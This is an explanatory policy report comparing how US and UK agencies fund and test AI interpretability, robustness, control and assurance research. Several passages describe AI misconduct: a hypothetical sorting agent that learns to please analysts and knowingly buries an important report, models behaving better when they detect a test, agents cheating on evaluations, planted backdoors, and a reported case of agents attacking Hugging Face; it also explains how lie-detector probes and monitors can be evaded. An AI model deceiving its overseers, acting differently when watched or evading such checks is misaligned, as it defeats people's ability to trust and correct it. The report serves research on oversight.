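An official who certifies a system needs to know what a test score implies about how the system will perform in use. Suppose the official will accept at most one failure in 10,000 uses. If testers run *n* independent, representative trials without a failure, they can be 95% confident that the true failure rate is below about 3/*n*. To show with that confidence that the system meets the official's limit, they would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

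This calculation doesn't cover attackers, because they don't choose their inputs at random. A certificate would therefore also have to specify the attacker, such as someone who can send 100,000 messages but cannot see the model's weights. DARPA wants agreed categories of attack, common metrics for performance against adaptive attackers, and repeatable red-team exercises.

Red teams create a further statistical problem because they look at early results and then concentrate on apparent weaknesses, whereas ordinary margins of error assume that testers fixed their plan in advance. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses the same problem in interpretability experiments, using margins that remain valid when researchers monitor an experiment as it runs or adapt it towards suspected failures. Asiaee used these margins to certify some causal claims about small image models and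 GPT-2 Small, an early language model, and found that some apparent differences between methods lacked statistical support.

Each certificate applies only to a stated range of inputs and interventions. Stating a similar range could help red teams report their results honestly, but an attacker can choose inputs outside it. The challenge is so difficult because a valid measurement doesn't guarantee a safe system.

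Developers can also spoil a benchmark by training on its questions. Kelley (2026) reported in *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* that NIST would use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas. That should make the scores harder to inflate, but private questions alone do not show how a model would respond to a determined attacker.

DARPA could have set targets for AI Forge. GARD had a final success rate to reach, and TrojAI had a maximum error score. Another current programme aims to cut the number of test points for new military equipment by a factor of ten, according to DARPA's *CyPhER Forge*. A target for AI Forge might be to find the exact cause of 80% of failures in runs of more than 100 steps. Leaving targets open can be reasonable where nobody yet agrees on what to measure, because a bad target would push teams towards the wrong problem. But failure attribution already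 has datasets and scores, so at least that challenge could have had a threshold. Without one, a team can improve exact-step accuracy from 29% to 35% and describe the challenge as partly solved.

### What changed in the second cycle

The second list, which GovSignals published in the autumn, has nine challenges in four groups. The last column of this table gives each challenge's closest match from the first list, judging by the titles.

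| Group | Second-cycle challenge | Closest first-cycle challenge |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Predict emerging failure | Internal causes of behaviour |
| Interpretability | Establish causal accountability | Failures after many steps |
| Control | Enforce authorised bounds | Sandboxes |
| Control | Verify steerability as objectives and conditions change | Steerable models |
| Control | Control autonomous research and experimentation | Part of the sandbox challenge |
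| Robustness | Preserve mission integrity against adaptive adversaries | Adaptive attackers |
| Robustness | Sustain secure and available AI through compromise and disruption | No single match |
| Assurance | Verify scientific results from AI that exceeds human expertise | Evaluating AI that does science (interpretability) |
| Assurance | Maintain defensible mission assurance over time | Tests that predict performance (control) |

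Making assurance a separate group corrects an oddity in the first list, which put the evaluation of scientific results under interpretability. A chemist can check whether a proposed compound works without knowing how the model produced it. The new group also allows for trust in a system to expire, because evidence that justified using it in one mission may no longer apply after an update or against a new opponent.

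The most striking addition is control of autonomous research. The first guide mentioned an "AI scientist" that might behave dangerously, but only as an example of how a sandbox could be used. By August 2026, Marge was calling two AI models released that February examples of "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that helps to improve AI. Companies, as well as the armed forces, need to control systems that run experiments or write the code for their successors.

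None of the new titles mentions poisoned data, automated explanations or benchmarks. DARPA may have included them under broader headings, since poisoned data is one form of "compromise" and a benchmark could support mission assurance. The wording still matters to universities because, according to GovSignals, a team that is not selected in one cycle can submit a revised idea later only if it fits the challenges published for that cycle. A group working on data poisoning might now have to present its work as a way of recovering from an attack.

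The interpretability group's question has also become more practical. It is now whether researchers can detect failures "early enough to act" and establish what caused them. That would be fairly easy to turn into a target, such as ten minutes' warning of 80% of failures with no more than one false alarm a week, but the published list gives no figures.

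## How the United Kingdom and other governments fund the same research

On 30 July 2025, a week after the Action Plan appeared, the British government opened the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for research on keeping advanced AI under control. "Alignment" means making AI systems act as people intend. The AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a civilian body that tests leading AI models, runs the fund. The British institute therefore both tests models and funds research, whereas in the US the NIST centre tests models and the plan relies on DARPA and NSF to fund research.

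### Who pays for the Alignment Project

The institute raised much of the money from other organisations. The first backers included the Canadian AI Safety Institute, the research charity Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services (AWS) and the AI company Anthropic. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* announced a second group of backers in February 2026, which brought the total to over £27 million. The Australian government's AI safety institute joined at the same time.

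OpenAI gave the most publicised contribution, $7.5 million (about £5.6 million), or roughly a fifth of the total. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* argues that outside researchers should explore ideas that do not fit any one company's plans, in case today's main methods stop working. It also says that OpenAI's money would not influence the selection of projects. However, UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* allowed each funder to score applications by its own criteria. OpenAI probably had little influence on the first round because it joined after experts had reviewed the proposals, but a company that joined before a later round could have more.

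By August 2026, the fund had awarded over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project*. The average grant is about £450,000, or $600,000 at the exchange rate OpenAI used. The round totals about $36 million, more than twice the cost of ten AI Forge awards at the first-cycle limit of $1.5 million each.

Grantees can also get computing power. At the launch, the UK government promised up to £5 million in AWS cloud credits, and the institute offers credits for querying commercial models. Researchers who need dedicated hardware for security reasons can ask for it. It is unclear whether the £27 million includes these credits, so the comparison with AI Forge, whose award limit excludes computing, is approximate.

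### How the institute chose the projects

Applicants first sent a short expression of interest, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on what they would deliver and 200 on the budget. UK AISI received more than 800, from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The published timetable allowed one week between the deadline and the first decisions. The institute shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60, about 7% of the original applications.

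A "research sponsor", an expert from the institute, spent three or four weeks helping each shortlisted team improve its methods, plan and budget. Sponsors had no say in the final assessment, to prevent them from favouring proposals they had helped to write. A DARPA programme manager, by contrast, could recommend a team for funding after giving it this much help. A separate panel judged the full applications on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability to deliver, and a selection board made the decisions.

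One of the winners was LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* reported at the launch that Bengio was on the fund's advisory board. A separate panel assessed the applications and the institute had rules on conflicts of interest, so the overlap doesn't show favouritism. Alignment research is a small field, and a fund that wants advice from its best-known researchers will often receive applications from them too.

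The terms in UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) are much more open than AI Forge's:

| | Alignment Project, first round | AI Forge, first cycle |
|---|---|---|
| Who can lead a project | Universities, non-profits and companies in any country | US universities and military academies |
| Applications per institution | No limit | One |
| Usual maximum award | £1 million (about $1.3 million) | $1.5 million, plus computing |
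| Recommended length | 6 to 24 months, or 4 to 6 if the institute pays directly | 12 months |
| Projects publicly named by early December 2026 | 60 | None |

Grantees own what they invent, but the Alignment Project receives a free worldwide licence to use it. Companies may have to accept venture capital instead of a grant and give investors a share of the business. Those investors may want to keep results confidential, so the institute decides on publication limits case by case.

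The institute keeps some control after an award. It pays monthly in arrears when teams report on their milestones, and typically expects a monthly call with the research sponsor. If a team cannot finish, the funders can stop paying or ask for part of the money back. However, teams do not compete for later phases, and no single official both designs the programme and picks the teams. The Alignment Project therefore resembles a closely supervised grant scheme more than an ARPA-style programme.

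### What the research agenda asks for

UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets two goals: to find ways to stop AI systems from taking dangerous actions even when they attempt them, and to find ways to design systems that do not attempt them. The first goal is AI control in the narrower sense that safety researchers use. The agenda focuses mainly on systems that work against their operators, whereas most of DARPA's challenges concern failures and outside attackers.

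The institute's researchers derived many of the questions from sketches of safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. UK AISI explained that its alignment team would sketch a safety case for a promising method, look for gaps, and turn each gap into a problem that an existing academic field could work on. For example, the argument that two AI systems debating each other will expose any false claim fails if one of them can make a claim that takes far longer to refute than to state. Whether a system can do this is a question in theoretical computer science that someone can work on without having studied AI safety.

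The agenda is therefore arranged by discipline, from most theoretical to most experimental. The Alignment Project also favours areas that its organisers think safety researchers underrate. For example, the economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives could shape the behaviour of AI systems, including systems built to forget certain things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might let developers predict what kind of model they will get. LawZero is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the exchange.

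UK AISI's *Interpretability*, which sets out the agenda's questions on the subject, starts with lie detection. A simple lie detector, called a linear probe, calculates a weighted sum of a model's internal activity as the model writes a statement, much as the stop-sign classifier did with pixels. Researchers choose the weights so that the sum is positive for lies and negative for honest statements in a set of examples. But it is hard to know what the probe has learned. If every lie in the examples is also false, the probe may detect falsehood instead of deception. It would then flag a model that made an honest mistake and miss one that misled a user with carefully chosen facts. The institute asks whether researchers can separate a model's intention to deceive from its beliefs about what is true and what the user thinks.

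Training a model against a lie detector can also make the detector less reliable. If a developer penalises a model whenever the detector classifies a statement as a lie, the model may become more honest, or it may learn to lie in ways that the detector misses. The agenda therefore includes the questions of how much such training degrades detectors, and whether there is an internal mechanism that any model must use to deceive people.

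Several detectors may catch more lies than one. If three detectors each miss 20% of lies and their errors are independent, all three will miss only 0.8% of lies (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if each wrongly flags 5% of honest statements as lies, at least one will flag about 14% of them. The three may also miss the same lies, especially if researchers trained them on the same examples, in which case combining them is little better than using one.

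The institute also wants methods that will keep working as AI changes. Researchers often work out what a feature inside a model means by looking at which words activate it. This becomes harder if future models do much of their reasoning internally without writing it out, or use concepts that people do not have. The agenda suggests practising on systems that already surpass people in a narrow field, such as chess programs.

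Other questions concern models that behave better when they recognise a test. Researchers might find and suppress the internal signal for "this is a test", or alter a model's beliefs and see what it does. They might also search a model's internals for situations in which it would behave maliciously. This resembles trigger inversion in TrojAI, but nobody needs to have planted the behaviour, and the trigger could be a complicated situation instead of a patch or a phrase.

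A separate scheme, the institute's Challenge Fund, covers most of the work on attacks by people. Launched in March 2025, it offers £50,000 to £200,000 per project for research on problems such as misuse and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, according to UK AISI's *Grants*. An earlier programme selected 20 projects on risks from AI in systems such as power grids, hospitals and financial markets. Britain therefore funds work on both weaknesses that the American plans address, but its larger fund is for alignment.

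### Whether the funding will continue

When the institute announced the first grants, it promised to open applications for another round in the summer of 2026. By August it said on its website that a similar programme was unlikely that year, although it expected to offer other academic grants. A team with good results from a six-month project could not count on being able to apply again, and an AI Forge team was in a similar position after its 12 months.

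In October, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute's testing and research. This is over four times the size of the Alignment Project, but the announcement did not mention grants. Earlier that month, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) reported that the institute was evaluating the latest generation of models and helping to plan the response to serious incidents involving AI agents. Because the institute both tests models and funds research, it may delay the research when new models need more urgent attention.

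### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain also has the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which is modelled on DARPA but has no defence mission. Its Safeguarded AI programme, announced with a budget of £59 million, aims to provide mathematical guarantees about what an AI system will do in a particular setting, such as running an electricity grid. Engineers would precisely describe the setting and the acceptable outcomes, and software would check a proof that the AI's plan leads only to those outcomes. The teams in ARIA's *Funded projects* therefore include specialists in formal verification (proving that software meets a specification) and category theory, a branch of mathematics that describes how systems fit together. The guarantee is reliable only to the extent that the description of the setting is accurate, and DARPA's CLARA has the same limit. ARIA runs the programme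 independently of the AI Security Institute, but is one of the Alignment Project's backers.

### Canada, China, the European Union, Germany and Japan

Canada comes closest to the British arrangement. In November 2024, its government launched the Canadian AI Safety Institute under the innovation ministry, with C$50 million over five years. CIFAR, a research organisation that also backs the Alignment Project, funds academics who propose their own projects, while the National Research Council, a government laboratory, works on questions the government chooses. The budget is small, but this division lets the government get answers to its immediate questions without directing all the research.

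China's National Natural Science Foundation, the country's main civilian funder of basic research, has a major research plan on "explainable and generalisable" AI that began several years before the American Action Plan. Its published guidelines cover three broad subjects: the principles behind deep learning, new methods that people can understand and that work across many tasks, and the use of those methods in science. Researchers at universities and institutes compete for grants. The plan supports work on explanation largely as a way to improve AI, so it deals less with deception or attack than the British and American agendas do.

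The European Union funds this research through Horizon Europe, its general research programme. The European Commission writes the topics, which in 2024 included "Explainable and Robust AI", and usually pays groups of universities and companies from several countries. The law that established Horizon Europe limited it to civil applications. In Japan, the education and science ministry sets broad objectives and the Japan Science and Technology Agency funds academic teams to meet them, including through a programme on trustworthy AI that began in 2020. A senior researcher oversees each programme and chooses the teams with the help of advisers, somewhat like a DARPA programme manager.

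Germany is the only one of these countries that involves defence directly. Its defence and interior ministries set up the Cyberagentur in 2020 to commission ambitious security research, and the agency has run a staged competition on evaluating generative AI models for security uses. Germany also has a civilian innovation agency, SPRIND, so either agency could sponsor an ARPA-style programme on AI.

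### What a civilian funder can do

The British case shows that a civilian body can start this kind of research quickly. The Alignment Project took about seven months from its launch to name its grantees, whereas AI Forge had named none six months after its launch. The Alignment Project's civilian status probably also made it easier to fund researchers in other countries and to share the cost with foreign governments. Some of the money went to American academics at Stanford, Yale and MIT.

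It also persuaded AI companies to publicly commit support, which AI Forge apparently has not done. But the companies have mainly offered money and credits, so a team working on lie detection may have the same trouble getting access to the internals of leading models as an AI Forge team. According to its website, the institute has "priority access to top models", but it does not promise this to grantees.

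Civilian funders have more trouble getting research into use. The institute can use a better lie detector in its own tests, and its applicants had to explain how their results would be useful. However, it does not buy AI systems on the scale of the American armed forces, and AI companies can ignore the methods it recommends. A civilian fund is also unlikely to learn whether an attack works on a military drone in bad weather, since that takes equipment and secrecy like SABER's.

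## What the plans mean by interpretability and robustness

Britain and the United States both fund "interpretability" research, but a British team might study whether a model is lying, while an American team might trace an agent's mistake through a hundred steps. The plans differ just as much in what they mean by "robustness".

Suppose an agent built on a language model sorts 2,000 intelligence reports a day, passing the 50 it ranks highest to an analyst and filing the rest. One morning it files a report about an intercepted email that mentions missile parts leaving a port, and nobody reads the report until the ship has gone. There are several possible causes. The email may have contained trade jargon that the agent had rarely seen, or the sender may have worded it to get past AI software. Someone may have planted a backdoor in the model, or broken into the agency's computers and tampered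 with the agent. Or the agent may have recognised that the report was important and filed it anyway. The analyst can't tell these five cases apart, because in each one the report doesn't arrive.

### Three meanings of interpretability

In DARPA's XAI programme, explanations were meant to help users decide when to trust a system. Gunning and Aha write that DARPA chose "explainable" over "interpretable" or "transparent" because it wanted to help people understand AI through effective explanations. They define explainable AI as systems that can explain their reasons to a user, describe their strengths and weaknesses, and convey how they will behave in future.

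The missed report doesn't fit this definition well. XAI's typical analyst received recommendations and had to weed out false alarms, but a filed report comes with no recommendation to explain. It would be more useful for the analyst to know the agent's weaknesses. Reading the other 1,950 reports at two minutes each would take 65 hours, but an analyst who knew that the agent was bad at shipping jargon could pick out, say, 60 reports from ports and read them in two hours. DARPA would have tested an explanation by comparing how many missed reports analysts found with and without it.

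An explanation could pass that test without being accurate. In the call for proposals, Gunning suggested that researchers might use "story generation" to "rationalize" plausible explanations for models they could study only from the outside. A story that led analysts to the right reports would have improved their performance even if it gave the wrong cause for the model's output.

An engineer who has to repair the agent needs causal knowledge of the model's internals, which is the subject of AI Forge's first interpretability challenge. To test whether a suspected mechanism pushed the report down, the engineer would alter it, run the agent again and see whether the report now reached the top 50. A stricter test would be to predict which other reports the same mechanism would push down. The Institute for Progress's proposed map of how models process information and the British institute's questions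 about lie detection also concern this kind of knowledge.

An investigator may need only a reliable record. Another AI Forge challenge is to produce "verifiable records of system interactions", which DARPA wants operators to use to analyse errors and assign accountability. A related challenge, listed under control, would add a history of the system's components, including changes since the last version. If Monday's version of the agent ranked the report 12th and Tuesday's ranked it 1,400th, the record would point to the update, even if nobody understood how either version worked.

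These three kinds of understanding used to come together. Early AI systems reasoned from explicit rules and could print every step. The printed steps were both a record and a causal account, and they gave researchers a starting point for explanations, though according to Gunning and Aha even this fell short of what users needed. For most neural networks, a researcher can have any one of the three without the others. DARPA's CLARA programme is trying to bring back steps that people can check.

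AI Forge's definition of interpretability covers all of them, since it requires methods suited to different users. In practice the emphasis has moved towards causes and records. Marge summarises the aim as "precise diagnostic visibility, enabling auditable AI". The missed report would be hard to detect early, as the second cycle requires, because the agent files 1,950 reports every day and a monitor would see no unusual event.

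### Four meanings of robustness

GARD dealt mainly with resistance to small changes in a system's input. Under its definition, the missed report is a robustness failure only if someone manipulated what the agent read, for instance by rewording the email without changing its meaning.

GARD measured a defence by the share of lost accuracy it restored. Suppose the agent normally catches 90% of important reports, but none that a sender has disguised. To meet GARD's final target of more than 95%, a defence would have to catch more than 85.5% of the disguised reports. It could still miss almost one in 20 of the reports that the agent would have caught if they had not been disguised. The report of the missile shipment might be one of them, and it would count the same as any other important report in the score.

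TrojAI looked for behaviour that an attacker had planted in a model. IARPA notes that the trigger can be something natural that appears only when the attacker wants it to. In the example, it could be the name of a shipping company that the sender uses only for illegal cargo. The agent would sort every ordinary test report correctly, so TrojAI's evidence would come from a detector that examined the model before anyone used it and estimated the probability that it had a backdoor.

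TrojAI's definition of a trojan includes the attacker's intent. Reese and colleagues describe trojans as backdoors "intentionally embedded within an AI model". If the agent had picked up the same blind spot by accident, a detector that reported it would probably have been marked as raising a false alarm. The AI Security Office proposed by the Institute for Progress would count both deliberate and accidental blind spots.

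Machine-learning researchers also use "robustness" to mean reliability when conditions change, such as when senders start using unfamiliar jargon. GARD excluded most of this. AIQ comes closer to covering it, since it would require predicting, before the test, how many important reports the agent would miss. China's research plan on "explainable and generalisable" AI covers this kind of reliability.

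AI Forge deals with changing conditions mostly under control and assurance. An agent that could detect its limits would flag the jargon-filled report as one it could not judge and send it to the analyst. DARPA would need evidence that the agent's confidence estimates were accurate. For example, if the agent assigned 70% confidence to its sorting of each of 100 reports, it should have sorted about 70 correctly.

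SABER tests whether a whole system can survive a campaign of attacks. DARPA's call for SABER gives the example of an attacker who breaks into the data used to retrain a vehicle's software, so that the vehicle fails in one environment but still does well on test ranges. A similar attack could teach the sorting agent to ignore ports.

The programme's boundaries can look odd to the analyst. Breaking in to alter the agent's weights would be a valid attack, but deleting the report from the analyst's queue after the agent has flagged it would not, because SABER excludes direct attacks on anything downstream of the AI. SABER would not test this agent anyway, because it leaves out language models.

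AI Forge's robustness research also covers the whole system and includes language models. In the second cycle, it extends to restoring secure operations after an attack, so a system can be robust even if the model inside it is not. By that standard, the agency might have done well if the email fooled the agent but a separate keyword search found the report an hour later.

### How each plan would judge the missed report

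The table applies each plan's stated aims to the example.

| Plan | When the missed report would count as a failure | Evidence the plan would demand |
|---|---|---|
| XAI | If the explanations did not help the analyst notice the agent's weakness | Experiments on analysts with and without explanations |
| GARD | If the sender had disguised the email | Share of lost accuracy that a defence restores |
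| TrojAI | If someone had planted a backdoor | A detector's estimate, scored on models whose history the testers know |
| AIQ | If the agent missed more reports than researchers had predicted | Predicted and measured error rates |
| SABER | Never, because it excludes language models | For the systems it does test, the damage, time and cost of an attack |
| CLARA | If the agent had reasoned wrongly from its facts and rules | A chain of reasons that people or software can check |
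| AI Forge | Whatever the cause, but each project covers one challenge | Causal experiments, records or attack tests, with no numerical targets |
| AI Security Office | If the model had a backdoor, planted or accidental | Attempts to corrupt models and tests of the defences |
| Alignment Project (UK) | Mainly if the agent had withheld the report knowingly | Signs of intent inside the model, and its behaviour when it believes nobody is checking |
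| Safeguarded AI (UK) | If filing the report broke the agreed specification | A mathematical proof that software can check |

The table leaves out the Action Plan, which does not define its terms, and the Federation of American Scientists memo on a research consortium, which has other priorities.

For Safeguarded AI, the specification would be hard to write. Engineers can state the safe range of voltages on an electricity grid, but anyone who could formally define an "important" report would already have solved much of the sorting problem.

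### What alignment researchers want to know

Alignment researchers usually want evidence about whether a model's goals are what they appear to be. They would probably treat the jargon case as a limit on the agent's ability, and would worry much more if the agent had understood the report and filed it anyway.

This could happen without anyone intending it. Suppose the developer rewarded the agent whenever analysts approved of its selections, and analysts tended to approve of reports that confirmed their existing beliefs. The agent might learn to please analysts instead of informing them. It could sort well for months, because useful reports are often welcome ones, and then bury a report that contradicted the official view. Ordinary accuracy tests might not distinguish this agent from one trying to find the most important reports.

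A single missed report would not show which kind of agent it was. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* counts the "omission of key information" as deception only when an AI system produces false beliefs systematically. Researchers would therefore look for a pattern, perhaps by giving the agent 200 reports that experts consider important. If it filed 2 when told that a supervisor would check its work and 20 when told that nobody would, a lack of ability could not easily explain the difference.

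The agent might take more care when someone is checking, so the researchers would also look inside the model for signs that it had recognised the 20 reports as important. This use of causal interpretability is harder than finding the mechanism behind a low ranking. A detector might respond to what analysts are likely to consider important instead of what the agent concluded, much as a lie detector can respond to falsehood instead of deception.

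Alignment researchers could also find a problem that would not count as one under most of the plans. For example, an agent that sorted every report correctly only because it expected someone to check would still have the wrong goal.

DARPA's first AI Forge guide discusses this problem, but treats it as a matter of control rather than interpretability. The guide covers goals that developers specify badly, and goals that seem right in training but lead to failure in new situations. It gives "internal misalignment" as a reason to put agents in sandboxes, and it calls for tests that probe for deception and "goal drift". The closest interpretability challenge is understanding how agents form goals and plans. Under interpretability, the guide mentions deception only when discussing explanations that might mislead their readers.

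This matters for the missed report because control methods would have trouble catching it. A sandbox blocks actions an agent has no permission to take, and this agent has permission to file reports. Software that corrects an agent while it is running needs a signal that something has gone wrong. The agency could have a second model or a person re-sort a sample of the filed reports, but that would show how often the agent misses important ones, not why.

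### Broad wording and its cost

Supporters of the American plans can argue that broad wording made the research politically possible. An officer can take "interpretability" to mean knowing when to rely on a system, a company can take it to mean debugging, and an alignment researcher can take it to mean searching for hidden goals. All three can support the same programme, and the same causal tools might eventually serve them all. NSF describes AI Forge's control research as both providing evidence of reliable behaviour today and preparing for human control of more capable systems later, which lets people who disagree about future AI support the same work.

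AI Forge has attracted wide interest from companies, agencies and universities. *Announcing the next phase of AI Forge* shared AI Forge's request for information on LessWrong, an online forum popular with alignment researchers. It summarised the three subjects as "actionable understanding", "reliable performance" and "secure AI for contested environments".

Outside groups have also connected military usefulness with misalignment. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that the incident raised questions about misaligned behaviour and undermined trusted uses of AI. It called for work on the technical basis of AI assurance and warned that failures in intelligence agencies are unlikely to face public scrutiny.

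Other governments have emphasised the word "safety". The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) came out of an international meeting that Singapore organised to encourage investment in safety research, so that the research keeps pace with AI's abilities. That purpose is clearer, but it might not have persuaded an American administration that had just removed "Safety" from the name of its AI institute.

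The objection to broad wording is that it lets a programme succeed without addressing misalignment. According to GovSignals, each AI Forge application must address a single challenge. Three of the first 15 challenges, those on steerable models, sandboxes and predictive tests, deal directly with misaligned goals or deception. If the Governing Council funded five projects on different challenges, chosen at random, the chance that it would fund none on these three would be about one in four. The council will not choose at random, but neither DARPA nor NSF has announced a rule that would prevent this outcome.

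Even a team working on one of those three challenges could avoid the subject. It could build an agent that asks for help when it is uncertain, and DARPA could reasonably call this a success. But an agent that files a report to please its analyst may not be uncertain, and so may not ask for help. The second cycle's wording does not settle the matter either. Its steerability challenge concerns changing "objectives", but the group's main question refers to the objectives of the mission, not to any that the model may have learned.

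The reply is persuasive, though it supports a better test more than narrower wording. An evaluator could test for hidden goals the way NIST tested for backdoors. It could train ten sorting agents, give some of them a hidden aim such as pleasing the analyst, and challenge teams to identify those agents and their aims. Officers and companies would have reason to support such a test, since an agent with a hidden aim is also an unreliable product.

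## How the work is divided between research agencies and the NIST centre

In the United States, the NIST centre, now called CAISSI, would be the obvious body to run a test for hidden goals. Since September 2026, the White House has added a voluntary agreement with AI companies and a task force, and both affect who does the testing.

### The centre's mandate

The centre is the government's main point of contact for AI companies. According to NIST, its mandate is to make voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified tests of AI abilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as hacking and biological or chemical weapons. It also develops guidelines for measuring and improving the security of AI systems, and helps companies write voluntary standards.

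The centre's mandate also includes assessing foreign systems, including how capable they are, who is adopting them and whether they contain backdoors. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and later GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June. Anyone can download the weights of both models, so the centre has the access that TrojAI's detectors require. The detectors would suit this work, but there is no public sign that the centre has adopted them.

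The centre's mandate includes "collaborative research" with industry and developing evaluation methods with the defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies. It does not mention interpretability or research grants.

### Budget, staff and output

Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). DARPA's 2024 budget came to more than that per day. The centre's British counterpart has about eight times as much money, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story that calls the American centre "tiny" and reports departures. The NIST centre does not seem to publish its staff size.

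The NIST centre also has no permanent head. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired them within days. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that the next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months and that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, became acting head.

The centre has still produced a fair amount this year. The table lists its main publications and agreements from NIST announcements.

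| Publication or agreement | Type of work |
|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-3, on the statistics of evaluating language models | Research on measurement |
| NIST AI 800-4, on monitoring AI systems after release | Review of current practice |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 | Tests of foreign models |
| Joint exercise with the UK's AI Security Institute | Testing |
| Agreement with the General Services Administration | Evaluation for federal buyers |
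| Agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit | Joint research |
| Practices for responding to incidents during training and evaluation | Guidance |
| Draft practices for evaluating uplift | Guidance, open for comment until 22 February 2027 |

ABC News reported on 8 November that the centre had stopped publishing its research. Congress had begun asking in August why the centre was no longer publishing reports on the safety of particular systems. On 24 November, the centre asked for comments on the draft described in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), so it has not stopped publishing altogether. But buyers can't learn how a particular model performed from guidance on how to run a test.

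### How measurement overlaps with research

DARPA and NSF usually pay universities and companies to develop new methods, while the NIST centre measures existing systems and writes guidelines based on good practice. For example, an NSF grant might support a new idea for protecting AI agents from planted instructions. A DARPA programme could turn the idea into working software, and the centre could then test it and advise companies on its use. NSF also supports shared equipment. In September 2026 it set up an operations centre for the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, which the University of California, San Diego, and the University of Texas at Austin will run together, according to *NSF Creates Operations Center for AI Research Resource* (Jamison, 2026).

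The division is less clear in practice because designing good tests is a research problem. The centre's latest draft is about uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. Suppose 100 people plan a laboratory procedure with an AI system and another 100 use only a web search. If 30 people in the first group succeed and 20 in the second, the measured uplift is 10 percentage points. But the margin of error is about 12 points either way, so the true uplift could be zero. To reduce the margin to 5 points, testers would need about 570 people in each group, and the developer might replace the model before they finished. A method that gave reliable answers with fewer people would be a scientific advance that XAI's teams could also have used.

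NIST AI 800-3 argues that evaluators should state which statistical model they use to analyse their results. Suppose an AI system gets 80 of 100 questions right and would give the same answers every time. Its accuracy on those questions is exactly 80%, but if they are a random sample from a much larger pool, its accuracy across the pool could plausibly be anywhere from 72% to 88%. An official choosing between this system and one that scored 84% needs to know whether the testers are reporting accuracy on the test questions or across the pool.

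The centre has also written about AI agents that cheat on evaluations, a topic close to AI Forge's challenge on tests that predict performance in use. NIST's web page *Super intelligence* (2017, revised September 2026) lists research and development alongside testing and standards as aims of the agency's AI work. Other parts of NIST do some of this work. Its Technology Test and Evaluation Division is starting a programme that keeps test material hidden from the researchers whose systems it evaluates, much as NIST did for IARPA in TrojAI.

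The centre can take part in outside research without funding it. For example, it has a cooperative research and development agreement with OpenMined, which develops ways to study data that the owner keeps private. Under such agreements, a federal laboratory can contribute staff and equipment but cannot give its partner money.

The division is even less clear in AI Forge. The centre is a partner, but nobody has publicly explained what it will contribute. It could set the research teams' final tests, though it would probably need extra money because AI Forge covers many more kinds of problem than TrojAI did.

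### Reasons to keep funding and testing apart

The work is divided mainly to keep testing independent. If the NIST centre paid a university $1.5 million to develop a defence and then found that the defence did not work, the centre would also be reporting that it had chosen badly. A separate tester has less reason to be lenient. DARPA accepted this argument when it kept GARD's defence and testing teams apart.

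Testing AI systems and funding research also call for different attitudes to failure. A DARPA programme manager can back ten unlikely ideas and be pleased if one succeeds, but a testing centre is useful only if its results are reliable. Its staff have to be good at designing repeatable measurements and explaining how uncertain the results are, which many inventive researchers find dull.

Separation might also help the centre keep companies' trust. Its agreements with developers are voluntary, and a company may be reluctant to lend a model to an organisation that also pays academics to find and publish the model's flaws. This is less of a concern because the British institute funds such research and still has early access to leading models, and because any company that lends a model for testing has to expect the testers to find flaws.

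Keeping research grants out of the centre would not protect it from political pressure, which is a more immediate worry. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the government had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. According to ABC News, critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others argue that closer contact with the White House could make the centre more prominent and bring it more money. Requiring the centre to publish its methods and results would address the critics' concern more directly than a rule about who pays for research.

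### Reasons to join them

A joint organisation could respond to new problems faster. Testers are often the first outsiders to see how a new model fails. Suppose the centre's staff notice that agents behave more cautiously when a task looks like a test. If they had a research budget, they could commission a study within weeks. At present they would have to persuade DARPA and its partners to include the problem in a future AI Forge call. Waiting for that call and then completing the project could easily take more than 18 months.

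Testers also know which results they could use. Academic researchers may improve a lie detector's score on a standard dataset when its main problem is that it takes too long to run or requires access that companies will not give. The British institute reduces this risk by drawing research questions from its own safety cases, though urgent tests may delay the research.

Some companies want the government to pay for both tests and the science behind them. Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) argues that the most advanced models should have to undergo government testing before release, and that governments should invest in the expertise and secure facilities to do it. Microsoft also wants governments to build on existing industry practices, which would save time but give companies more influence over how their models are tested.

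In the United States, having the NIST centre both fund and test research would be impractical without a much larger budget. Ten awards at AI Forge's first-cycle limit would cost $15 million, 50% more than the centre's entire budget. For now, it would be better for DARPA and NSF to keep funding research while the centre helps choose the problems and writes the tests before the teams start. IARPA and NIST worked in a similar way on TrojAI. This arrangement would keep the tester independent and avoid some of the delay, provided that DARPA paid for the extra tests.

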